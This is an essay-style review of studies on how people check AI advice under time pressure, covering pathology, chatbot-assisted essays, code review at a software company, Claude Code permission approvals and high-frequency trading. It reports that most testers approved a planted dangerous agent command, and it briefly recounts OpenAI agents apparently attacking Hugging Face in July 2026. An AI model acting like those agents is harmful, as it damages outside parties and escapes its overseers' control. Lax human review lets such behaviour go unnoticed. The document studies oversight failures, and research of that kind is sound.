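The reliance score also has a weakness, which the paper partly acknowledges. It records how far an estimate moved but not in which direction. A pathologist who went from 20% down to 10% after seeing the AI's 40% would score 0.25, although she had moved away from the advice. Two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart will also differ a little without any advice. If the countdown made people's estimates more erratic, the score could rise even if nobody gave the AI's estimate more weight. Nobody in the experiment repeated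 the task without the AI, which would have shown how large this effect is. A regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This is some reassurance, though erratic first estimates would also tend to produce this pattern.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports nearly the same figures for the same task, with reliance of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. It also has the same number of assisted estimates (560) and the same average confidence (3.64 on a five-point scale), so the data almost certainly come from the same experiment and should not count as a second confirmation. The paper adds a breakdown of confidence by condition. People rated their confidence at 3.65 without the time limit and 3.63 with it, so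 they felt about equally sure of their answers in both conditions.

### More reliance and worse reliance

Reliance on machine advice can rise without a decline in judgement. Suppose the fraud detector gives Ana a recommendation on each of 100 transfers, and 70 of the recommendations are right. With plenty of time, she accepts 56 of the right ones and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, and rejects the other 15 wrong ones. A transfer either is fraud or isn't, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives her the right answer, and she makes 56 + 15 = 71 correct decisions. In a hurry, she accepts 66 of the right recommendations and 21 of the wrong ones, rejects the other 9 wrong ones, and makes 66 + 9 = 75 correct decisions.

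Hurrying raised the number of recommendations she accepts from 71 to 87, and her overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations she accepts, from 50% to 70%. It also made her correct more often. If the machine had been right only half the time, and she had still accepted good and bad advice at the same rates with and without hurrying, hurrying would have lowered her score from 65 to about 62. At these acceptance rates, hurrying raises her score only when the machine is right more than about 58% of the time.

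For the purpose of checking advice, reliance gets worse when people become less able to tell good advice from bad. Ana accepted 80% of good advice and 50% of bad advice when she had time, a gap of 30 points. When she hurried, she accepted 94% and 70%, a gap of 24 points. She became slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, even though her overall results improved. An experimenter who reports only how often people agreed with the machine can't detect this, and one who reports only overreliance will miss the good advice that people stopped rejecting.

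By this standard, the pathology experiment shows that reliance increased, but not that it got worse. The average pathologist gave the AI's advice about half the weight, which is roughly what a rational person would give an independent, well-meant second opinion, according to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues. People usually give other people's advice only about 30%. The small increase from 0.48 to 0.54 took the pathologists from just below the rational benchmark to just above it. Their reliance would count as a failure if they had moved as far towards the AI's bad estimates as towards its good ones. They still moved towards the bad estimates, but less than towards the good ones.

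### A chatbot for ten minutes or thirty

In the pathology task, people could use extra time only to look harder. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task that left more room for deliberation. The researchers recruited 393 adults in the United States through an online platform and asked each to play a city council member. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering a settlement in exchange for an end to lawsuits, and each participant had to write an essay explaining whether to accept it. The evidence was seven documents of mixed quality, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his ninetieth birthday.

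Half the participants had 10 minutes and half had 30. In a pilot study with no limit, people had taken about 20 minutes. The researchers also assigned participants to have a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and loaded with the documents, for the first third of their time, the last third, throughout, or not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetitions and writing errors. A language model scored the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, with fairly good agreement. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

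| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Gain from extra time | Documents recalled, 10 min | Documents recalled, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

The people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes, but the ranking reversed with 30 minutes. The abstract's claim that early access improved performance under pressure and impaired it when time was sufficient is a little stronger than the data support. In the 10-minute groups, early and continuous users did significantly better than those who got the chatbot late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. In the 30-minute groups, essay scores did not differ significantly between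 any two groups.

The better-supported finding is that people who began on their own gained three to four points from the extra 20 minutes, while those who began with the chatbot gained about one (p < 0.001 for the interaction).

The essays suggest a reason. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not already given that person. With more time, people who had no chatbot produced 2.1 more of these arguments and late users 1.8 more, while early users produced only 0.28 more and continuous users 0.07. Early users with 30 minutes had 20 minutes alone after the chatbot switched off, as much time alone as the late users had, but they did much less with it. More time also barely increased the number of documents they consulted while writing. Having a ready-made set of arguments seems to have made the question feel settled.

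This harm differs from overreliance. The researchers found no case in their tests of the chatbot misrepresenting a document, so the early users were mostly not accepting false statements. They missed arguments they might have thought of themselves, a loss the diffusion model cannot represent. The chatbot did help deliberation on one measure. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got it late wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, with a gap between arguments for and against of 3.4 rather than 4.4. Eight of the 48 late users had argued only against the settlement before getting the chatbot, and they then added an average of about two arguments in its favour. With a 10-minute limit, late users had the chatbot for a little over three minutes at the end, and 38% of them reported that they could not use it effectively.

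### Advice before or after a first judgement

Psychologists studied how deadlines affect the use of automated advice well before chatbots. Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two experiments on luggage screening, in which people inspected X-ray images for either 4.5 seconds or longer. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable automated aid and some with an unreliable one. Earlier research had suggested that people rely more on such aids when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which reliance rose, but also cite work by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that it can fall when time is critical. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, which used a simulated medical search, Rieger and Manzey also raise the possibility that an aid might cancel out the harm a deadline does to the performance of people searching unaided.

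Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had online participants play doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and logical rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants needed no outside knowledge. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that worked but was second best scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. The researchers counted participants as overreliant when they gave the AI's wrong or second-best answer.

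In their first experiment, 159 participants worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without on-screen timers. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so the blocks without timers were no longer a fair comparison. In the second experiment, the researchers gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none.

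| Second experiment | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

This time, hurrying people substantially increased their overreliance when they saw the advice with the puzzle (p = 0.008), but their scores barely fell. This is partly because the AI gave imperfect advice in 40% of puzzles, so an 18-point rise in overreliance affected only about seven puzzles in a hundred. In roughly half of those, the accepted answer still earned half marks. Scores fell much more among hurried people without AI, from 0.66 to 0.51. Hurried people with advice also finished each puzzle in little more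 than half the time, so they earned about 65 points per hour, compared with about 37 for unhurried people.

The 60-second time limit was only a recommendation. The timer counted down, turned red at zero and then ran into negative numbers, but participants could keep working. People who saw the advice first took 41 seconds on average, which suggests that a visible timer can lead people to finish well before the recommended time.

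Asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice gave lower overreliance under the timers (0.44 against 0.59) and took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. A deadline may affect the two arrangements differently because the quickest option for people short of time is to copy the machine's answer if it is already on the screen, or to keep their own if they have already given one.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people have to look at a case before giving a first answer from the time they have to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of the first period depended on the task. People who had longer to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI, though they generally tended to keep their first answers. Swaroop and colleagues also describe the study as finding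 that a shorter final period usually reduced reliance on the AI.

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) summarise the research differently in *From 911 to Hospital*, an interview study with 25 emergency medical workers. They write that enough time after the AI's input "lowers blind adherence" to its recommendations. This claim and that of Cao and colleagues could both be true, although they appear to conflict. People with time to reconsider might accept more good advice that they would otherwise have ignored and also reject more bad advice, which would raise total agreement while reducing blind agreement. The finding that more time means more agreement counts against the view that a shorter deadline always makes people more obedient to machines, but without separate acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions, it doesn't show whether to lengthen a review.

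### People who choose to take longer

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided how much time people had, or at least put a clock in front of them. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, let people take as long as they liked and varied what they stood to lose. Fifty-two online participants diagnosed a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of the 40 images. The low-stakes group heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus for 75% accuracy. The other group heard that it was life-threatening, and could earn £4.50 for 90% accuracy. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

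People in the raised-stakes group took longer over each AI-assisted diagnosis but also accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Johnson assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference in stakes probably caused both effects, although the effect on overreliance was small to medium. Both groups gave the task the same median rating for importance, five out of five, so it isn't clear how much higher the stakes felt to the raised-stakes group.

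Johnson then asked whether slower decisions went with better use of advice, looking only at cases in which a person's unaided diagnosis had differed from the AI's. In the low-stakes group, slower deciders kept their own diagnosis more often, whether or not it was right. When the person had been right and the AI was wrong, each extra standard deviation of decision time multiplied the odds of keeping the right answer by about 3.1. When the AI was right and the person had been wrong, it multiplied the odds of accepting the correction by about 0.58.

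This is a correlation, since people chose how long to take. Someone who saw two clear symptoms that the AI had missed might have spent longer because she was preparing to disagree. The diffusion model produces the same pattern without time affecting judgement, because overruling the machine takes more evidence than confirming it. A reviewer's slow decisions will therefore include more rejections, both sound and unsound. Making the reviewer spend another ten seconds on every case would not necessarily turn acceptances into rejections. Johnson's statistical model accounts for some people being slower and some images being harder, but not for one person finding a particular image puzzling.

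In the raised-stakes group, the link between slower decisions and rejecting wrong advice more or less disappeared. The model multiplies the odds ratio of 3.1 by 0.32 for this group, which gives almost exactly 1. The group deferred more to incorrect advice overall, but the estimates don't support Johnson's description of participants as deferring more the longer they took.

### Whether quick answers weaken later checking

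People who get used to quick answers from a machine might become worse at noticing its errors, even when they have time. Two of these experiments provide some evidence on this question, but only over periods of less than an hour.

In the first alien experiment, one five-minute block with a timer was enough to keep people working fast in the next block, which had no timer. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people had learned to do the task quickly and kept doing so even where this reduced accuracy. Their pace may also have reflected skill, because people need less time for a puzzle they have practised.

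The chatbot experiment bears more directly on error detection, because participants later had to judge the documents themselves. Among people with 30 minutes, those who had used the chatbot throughout correctly rated the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for those who had not had it. They also remembered less of the content, correctly summarising an average of 2.0 documents instead of 3.0. Someone who doesn't remember what a source contained, or whether it was reliable, is poorly placed to catch a false summary of it later. However, on the study's closest test of spotting an error, which was telling true statements about the documents from false ones, people scored about the same whether or not they had used the chatbot, even when they had it early or throughout.

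Research on longer-term use relies mostly on self-reports. Zhi and colleagues cite one survey in which frequent users of AI tools reported weaker critical thinking, and another in which office workers with more confidence in generative AI reported thinking less critically. These patterns could arise because people who dislike checking use the tools more. People are also poor judges of their own thinking. In the council experiment, groups rated their own critical thinking almost equally, even though their essays differed a good deal.

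Hou and colleagues cite older research finding that operators who only monitor an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. This supports the worry about passive checking, but it concerns what people do while the automation is running. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to show that a habit weakens later checking. Researchers would have to give quick answers to one randomly chosen group for some weeks and withhold them from another, then give both groups the same faulty advice with ample time to check it.

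### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Cao and colleagues report how often people followed the AI. Rosbach and colleagues report how far people moved towards its advice, and Swaroop and colleagues report how often people accepted poor advice (overreliance). Johnson reports responses to right and wrong advice separately. A deadline that made people more willing to agree with everything would raise all of these measures. A deadline that left them no time to revise a first answer would lower the first two measures and overreliance, even though nobody had become better at spotting mistakes.

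Whether people should rely more on an AI under time pressure also depends on how its accuracy compares with theirs. If an AI scores 0.70 on a puzzle where unaided people score 0.66, or 0.51 when hurried, people have more reason to trust it when they are hurried. In pathology, some participants consistently did better than the AI and others did worse, so the same increase in reliance would have helped the weaker participants but held back the stronger ones.

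Tasks also differ in how easily people can check an answer. Checking an alien's medicine takes less effort than working it out, and a second-best medicine is especially easy to accept because it passes a quick test. The only way to check a tumour percentage is to count the cells. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study on predicting students' performance with AI, in which time limits kept people closer to the machine's answer. They also cite a study on consumers' price judgements, in which time pressure had no significant effect on how far people stuck to an initial figure. Both results would make sense if the effect of a deadline depends on what people could have done with the extra time.

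Differences between participants may affect reliance on machine advice more than time pressure does. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, then 10–15, then over 15), so the estimated gap between the least and most experienced groups was about three times the effect of the countdown. Only two participants had under five years' experience, so the estimate for that group is uncertain, and lower reliance also means ignoring good advice. In the alien experiments, people who overrelied in the first half tended to do so again in the second, with or without a timer. When an experiment has only a few dozen participants, its results can easily change depending on who signs up.

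### Short tasks with little at stake

The tumour estimates did not affect anyone's treatment, and the aliens and the contaminated town were fictional. The time limits range from a few seconds to half an hour. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), for example, people had 4 or 15 seconds to respond to morally difficult scenarios, with or without an AI's advice. Limits like these are closer to Ana's veto window than to throughput pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of specimens, and that a countdown on each image may not reproduce it. Pathologists with a full tray can choose which cases get a second look, which the experiment did not allow.

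The machines in these studies also made far more mistakes than most employers would tolerate. The AI gave wrong advice on 30% of Johnson's images and imperfect advice on 40% of the alien puzzles, and it was substantially off on about half the tissue images. Errors that frequent give people reason to stay alert, whereas a reviewer whose system errs once in 500 cases may stop checking altogether. The experiments could therefore understate overreliance at work. They could also overstate the harm from overreliance, since workplace systems would give reviewers fewer errors to miss.

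Experience with real emergencies may or may not protect people. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated cardiac case in which paramedics under high stress still carried out their well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. The stress in that simulation was broader than a time limit, but the result suggests that testing only one short, familiar step could miss most of the damage.

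Participants in these studies also had few ways to avoid answering. The pathologists had to give a percentage, and Swaroop's and Johnson's participants had to pick a medicine or a diagnosis. They could not hold a case until the next day, ask a colleague or phone the patient. The experiments therefore measure how people divide their trust between their own judgement and the machine's when they can rely on nothing else, but not how often a deadline makes someone like Ana forget that she could have asked the customer.

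## Workplace studies of people checking more machine output

The laboratory experiments set a time limit for each case, but in many offices the pressure comes from the length of the queue instead. Much of the field evidence on this kind of throughput pressure comes from software companies, where AI tools have sharply increased the amount of code engineers produce and the systems that store the code record who reviewed it and when.

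### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared version. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound on what other firms could expect.

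In early 2025, active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 they submitted 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. AI probably doesn't account for all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and adjusted for whatever affected the whole company in a given month, they put the gain at about 1.46 times. Reviewers have to read the additional changes whether or not AI produced them.

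The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Human review became less frequent and less thorough.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
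| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares don't show how the absolute numbers changed, because the company now handled about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before. If the earlier shares applied to those 100, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and gave about twice as many silent approvals as before.

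The number of comments is a crude measure of how thorough a review was, because a reviewer may read a change closely and approve it without comment, or object to a variable name without having understood the rest. The company's records don't show how long anyone spent reading, only elapsed time, which includes waiting. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or closure than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. So when people did review AI-written code, they don't seem to have approved it more readily than other code.

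Even so, pull requests that people reviewed carefully took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The equivalent figure for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of the work was skipping substantive human review, so the fall is not evidence of a recovery. Late in the period, the company had also begun to let some changes through with an AI review and an automatic approval. Amdahl's law gives managers a reason to cut checking in this way.

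The target also contributed to this, because it counted merged changes but not reviews. An engineer who spent an afternoon reviewing a colleague's difficult change added nothing to her own total. Indiana's welfare contract had the same flaw.

### What a steady revert rate can prove

Despite the thinner review, the company's usual warning signs changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly, and individual developers' revert rates did not rise when they started using AI.

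The records show no surge in changes that developers had to undo within days. This is evidence against the fear that human reviewers had been stopping many obviously broken changes that were now getting through. He and colleagues also checked whether authors followed their AI-written changes with repairs. In the one or two weeks after such a change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature there.

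The revert rate is much weaker evidence that the code is as good as before. Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays steady, the number of reverts rises as developers make more changes. At the level of AI use that developers had reached by April 2026, the researchers estimate 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests. Reverts also come after the changes they undo, so when volume is climbing quickly, the total includes many new changes whose faults nobody has had time to find, which lowers the rate.

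A revert also requires someone to notice a fault and choose to undo the change instead of patching it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer did rise, to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 2.1 times for new features. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Counts of reverts and patches also miss undiscovered security holes and working code that no one at the company understands.

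The merge rate is an even weaker measure because it now partly reflects approval of changes by machines rather than by people.

At least three explanations fit the flat figures. The automated reviewers may be catching what people used to catch, human review may never have caught many of the problems that lead to reverts, or faults may be building up where these measures can't detect them. To find out, the company could have experienced engineers review a random sample of the changes that skipped human review, with plenty of time, and count the serious faults.

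### Review in other projects

One company that is unusually keen on AI provides limited evidence, and wider surveys of shared code show less uniform results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traceable signs of AI. About 80% of pull requests without such signs received a formal review from someone other than the author, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

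That gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor. This suggests that a few very prolific people, whose work gets little review, account for most of the gap, and that the typical contributor's AI-assisted code gets about as much human review as any other. In a heavily automated group that the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, to below 30%. When the analysis follows the same active projects throughout, the rate falls only to about 40%, so part of the apparent decline comes from new projects that never had much review. The study also found fewer human comments per thousand lines of code, which is consistent with the silent approvals at He's company.

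In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors closed most pull requests written by a person with AI help without explicit review. Two-thirds of these came from people who did not own the code they were changing. These outsiders' AI-assisted changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. The lighter scrutiny of outsiders may not be a problem, because they may be sending in small corrections that need less review than core members' changes.

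*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gives some support to the milder reading. On average, projects merged pull requests from every coding agent it examined faster than human ones, possibly because the agents' changes were narrower and easier to assess. Yet pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones did. A quick merge is therefore weak evidence of neglect unless one also knows the size of the change. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author, which may be why they found that AI-written code moved through review more slowly, while these surveys found that it moved faster.

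### What users let a coding agent do

Pull requests come at the end of a piece of work, but coding agents can also ask for permission along the way, before they run a command or edit a file. A person then has to respond dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published figures on how its users respond in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

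| Measure | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with under 50 sessions | about 20% | February |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with about 750 sessions | over 40% | February |
| Turns that users interrupted, at about 10 sessions' experience | 5% | February |
| Turns that users interrupted, more experienced users | about 9% | February |
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% | August |
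| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% | August |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks bypassed | 25% | August |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. The February and August figures don't form a trend, since a session with full automatic approval may not be the same as one that began with the checks bypassed. The August article also reports that 62% of users had bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (direct instructions to the computer). That figure includes people who did so only once as well as those who do so regularly.

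The August figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. They are still the most direct public evidence of how people behave when they get the same kind of request from a machine all day.

Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, and they also interrupt more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise, with beginners approving each action in advance and so seldom needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. As they gain experience, users move from being in the loop, where the agent can't act until they approve, to being on the loop, where it acts by itself while they watch and can intervene.

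The interruptions are imperfect evidence of vigilance because users also interrupted for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which an AI model sorted by reason, about 32% supplied missing context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others happened because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since users who found the agent untrustworthy had probably stopped using it long before.

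### Inattention and safe requests

A high approval rate can come from careful review as well as from rubber-stamping. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the requests are dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only those five approves 99.5% of them. That is higher than the 97% average among Anthropic's users and almost the same as the 100% of a user who approves everything without reading.

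The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't agree to everything put in front of them. But a plan can be wrong in many more ways than a command to list the files in a folder, and a user may reject a plan merely because she prefers another approach. Without knowing how many plans and commands deserved rejection, nobody can infer from these rates that people read one more carefully than the other.

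To tell inattention from justified trust, researchers need to test people with requests known to be bad. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 86.4% approved it.

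If the testers approved ordinary requests at the 97% rate seen in the product, they approved good requests only about 11 percentage points more often than bad ones. That would make them worse at telling the two apart than in Ana's invented example, where hurrying left a gap of 24 points. The 11-point gap is a loose estimate because the two approval rates come from different people. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, but knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful.

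Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. None of these requests had a countdown. The diffusion model does not account for this decline. Testers may have come to expect harmless requests, since all the earlier ones had been harmless, or they may have been tired or keen to finish. Those who got through 50 requests might also have been hastier to begin with, unless the study placed the dangerous command at random.

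In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether a user approved an action because it was safe or because they were not paying attention, and the first habit can lead to the second. A user who has correctly approved several hundred harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and approving it without checking does no harm unless that command is an exception.

### Where the saved time went

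Hardly any of this evidence suggests that when software takes over routine work, people spend the time they save on hard cases by default. At He's company, writing code became much faster, and developers used their new capacity mainly to submit more code. The median reviewer still left comments on about three pull requests a month.

Businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models show a similar mismatch, with less human involvement in harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks. One reason is that nobody can approve every step of a job that has thousands. Complex work may also come from experienced users, who tend to leave agents alone. These figures rely on an AI model's classification of single actions, and a company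 may check the finished work where Anthropic cannot observe it.

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing work at a 200-person American technology company where employees had broad access to generative AI. She was regularly on site, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews across departments. She and her co-author, Aruna Ranganathan, described the research in *Harvard Business Review* while it was still in progress.

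In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described three changes. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They worked during what used to be breaks, sending the AI instructions over lunch or in the evening. And they kept several jobs going at once, reviewing code or sitting in a meeting while AI worked in the background. Often nobody had asked them to do this. They spoke of momentum while working, but when they looked back on the job as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off.

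Ye thinks this can become a cycle in which extra output raises expectations and higher expectations require more output. Workers would then face throughput pressure that they had at first imposed on themselves. This fits Wajcman's argument that people build the demand for speed into their use of a machine. But once a manager expects the higher output, workers can no longer freely return to their old pace.

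The evidence that decisions got worse is weaker. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the *Financial Times*, cites an eight-month study of a US technology company, almost certainly this one, as linking higher productivity with "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". Observation and interviews can show how people spend their days and how tired they feel, but establishing that decisions deteriorated would require measuring decision quality before and after, or a comparison with similar workers who had no AI. In the interview, Ye describes the effect as a risk, saying that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and increase errors over time. That is plausible and consistent with the account of the study, but it remains a hypothesis about a single firm.

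### Finding out afterwards

People who supervise a running agent instead of approving each step need to notice trouble in time. There is usually little to miss, since the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns have grown, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent can make many choices in that time. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* that later parts of the work may already depend on an early choice by the time a developer first sees it. The developer can still reject the result, but only by discarding much of the work that followed.

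In a more serious case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, the company concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

The seven-day gap illustrates Wiener's point about the off switch, because the company did not connect the attack with its agents until a week after halting them could have limited it. The gap doesn't measure how long the agents went unobserved, since working out who was behind an attack usually takes longer than noticing it.

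## Measurements of trading speed in financial markets

Financial markets are the best-measured case of decisions that happen faster than people can follow. Exchanges keep much finer records than He's software company, whose records show when a colleague approved a change but not how long anyone spent reading it. On the London Stock Exchange, a single clock stamps every message to a ten-millionth of a second. The price a moment later shows whether a trade was a good one, and the rules on speed change on known dates. American brokers, for example, have had to maintain risk controls on their automated orders since July 2011. For most of these decisions, people made their choices earlier, when they wrote the trading program.

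### A race for an outdated price

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the race for speed to the way exchanges process orders. Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund at £10.01 each and to buy 1,000 at £9.99. The dealer makes money from the difference between the two prices, called the spread. The fund tracks a share index, and futures on that index trade in another city.

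1. The futures price jumps, and every trading firm sees it. The fund's shares are now worth £10.05.
2. The dealer's offer at £10.01 is out of date, or "stale". Whoever buys at that price gains 4p a share, or £40.
3. The dealer sends a message cancelling the offer, while nine rival firms send orders to accept it.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the first one settles the matter.

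If all ten firms are equally fast, the dealer's cancellation arrives first in one race out of ten, and the dealer loses an average of £36 per race. If there is one such race for every 10,000 shares the dealer trades with ordinary investors, it has to charge them an extra 0.36p a share to break even.

All the firms in this example have the same information. The prize exists because the exchange treats time as continuous and must put one firm first, even when ten react to the same news at the same moment. Exchanges took this rule from human trading floors, where nobody could apply it to the microsecond.

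When rival firms are equally fast, each wins an average of £4 per race. A firm that gets one microsecond ahead wins £40 every time, so it has a good reason to buy faster equipment. Once the others have bought it too, each firm's average winnings return to £4, and each has the equipment to pay for. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to invest although all would be better off if none did.

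### Measured races in London

Ordinary market data omits failed attempts in these races, because an order that arrives too late does not change the list of open offers. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London exchange's complete message records, including failed attempts, with about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest British listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

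| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5–10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average prize | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Cost to trading outside races | 0.53 basis points |
| Estimated fall in the cost of trading if races ended | 17% |

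With margins this small, luck plays a part. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, but the exchange's computers processed it sooner. In about a fifth of races, the trade showed a loss one second later.

Someone who trades £10,000 of shares pays about 53p, or 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Aquilina and his co-authors agree that ordinary households need not worry about this cost. They estimate that the prizes from races to trade first total around £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated the global figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other reasonable definitions of a race.

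The 17% is also an inference, made by dividing the 0.53 basis points by the average spread that investors paid, which was just over 3, and assuming that dealers who no longer lost races would pass on the whole saving. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes the same tax as a third of the spread, which is about double the correct figure. A third is the share of the spread that corresponds to price movements in races, but dealers lose less than that on net because the winner of a race still pays them the spread.

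Races may be just as common elsewhere, but they are hard to confirm without the failed messages. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines Chicago futures trades that occur within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data can't rule out that traders are reacting to the previous trade or that the exchange's own systems are releasing orders in bunches.

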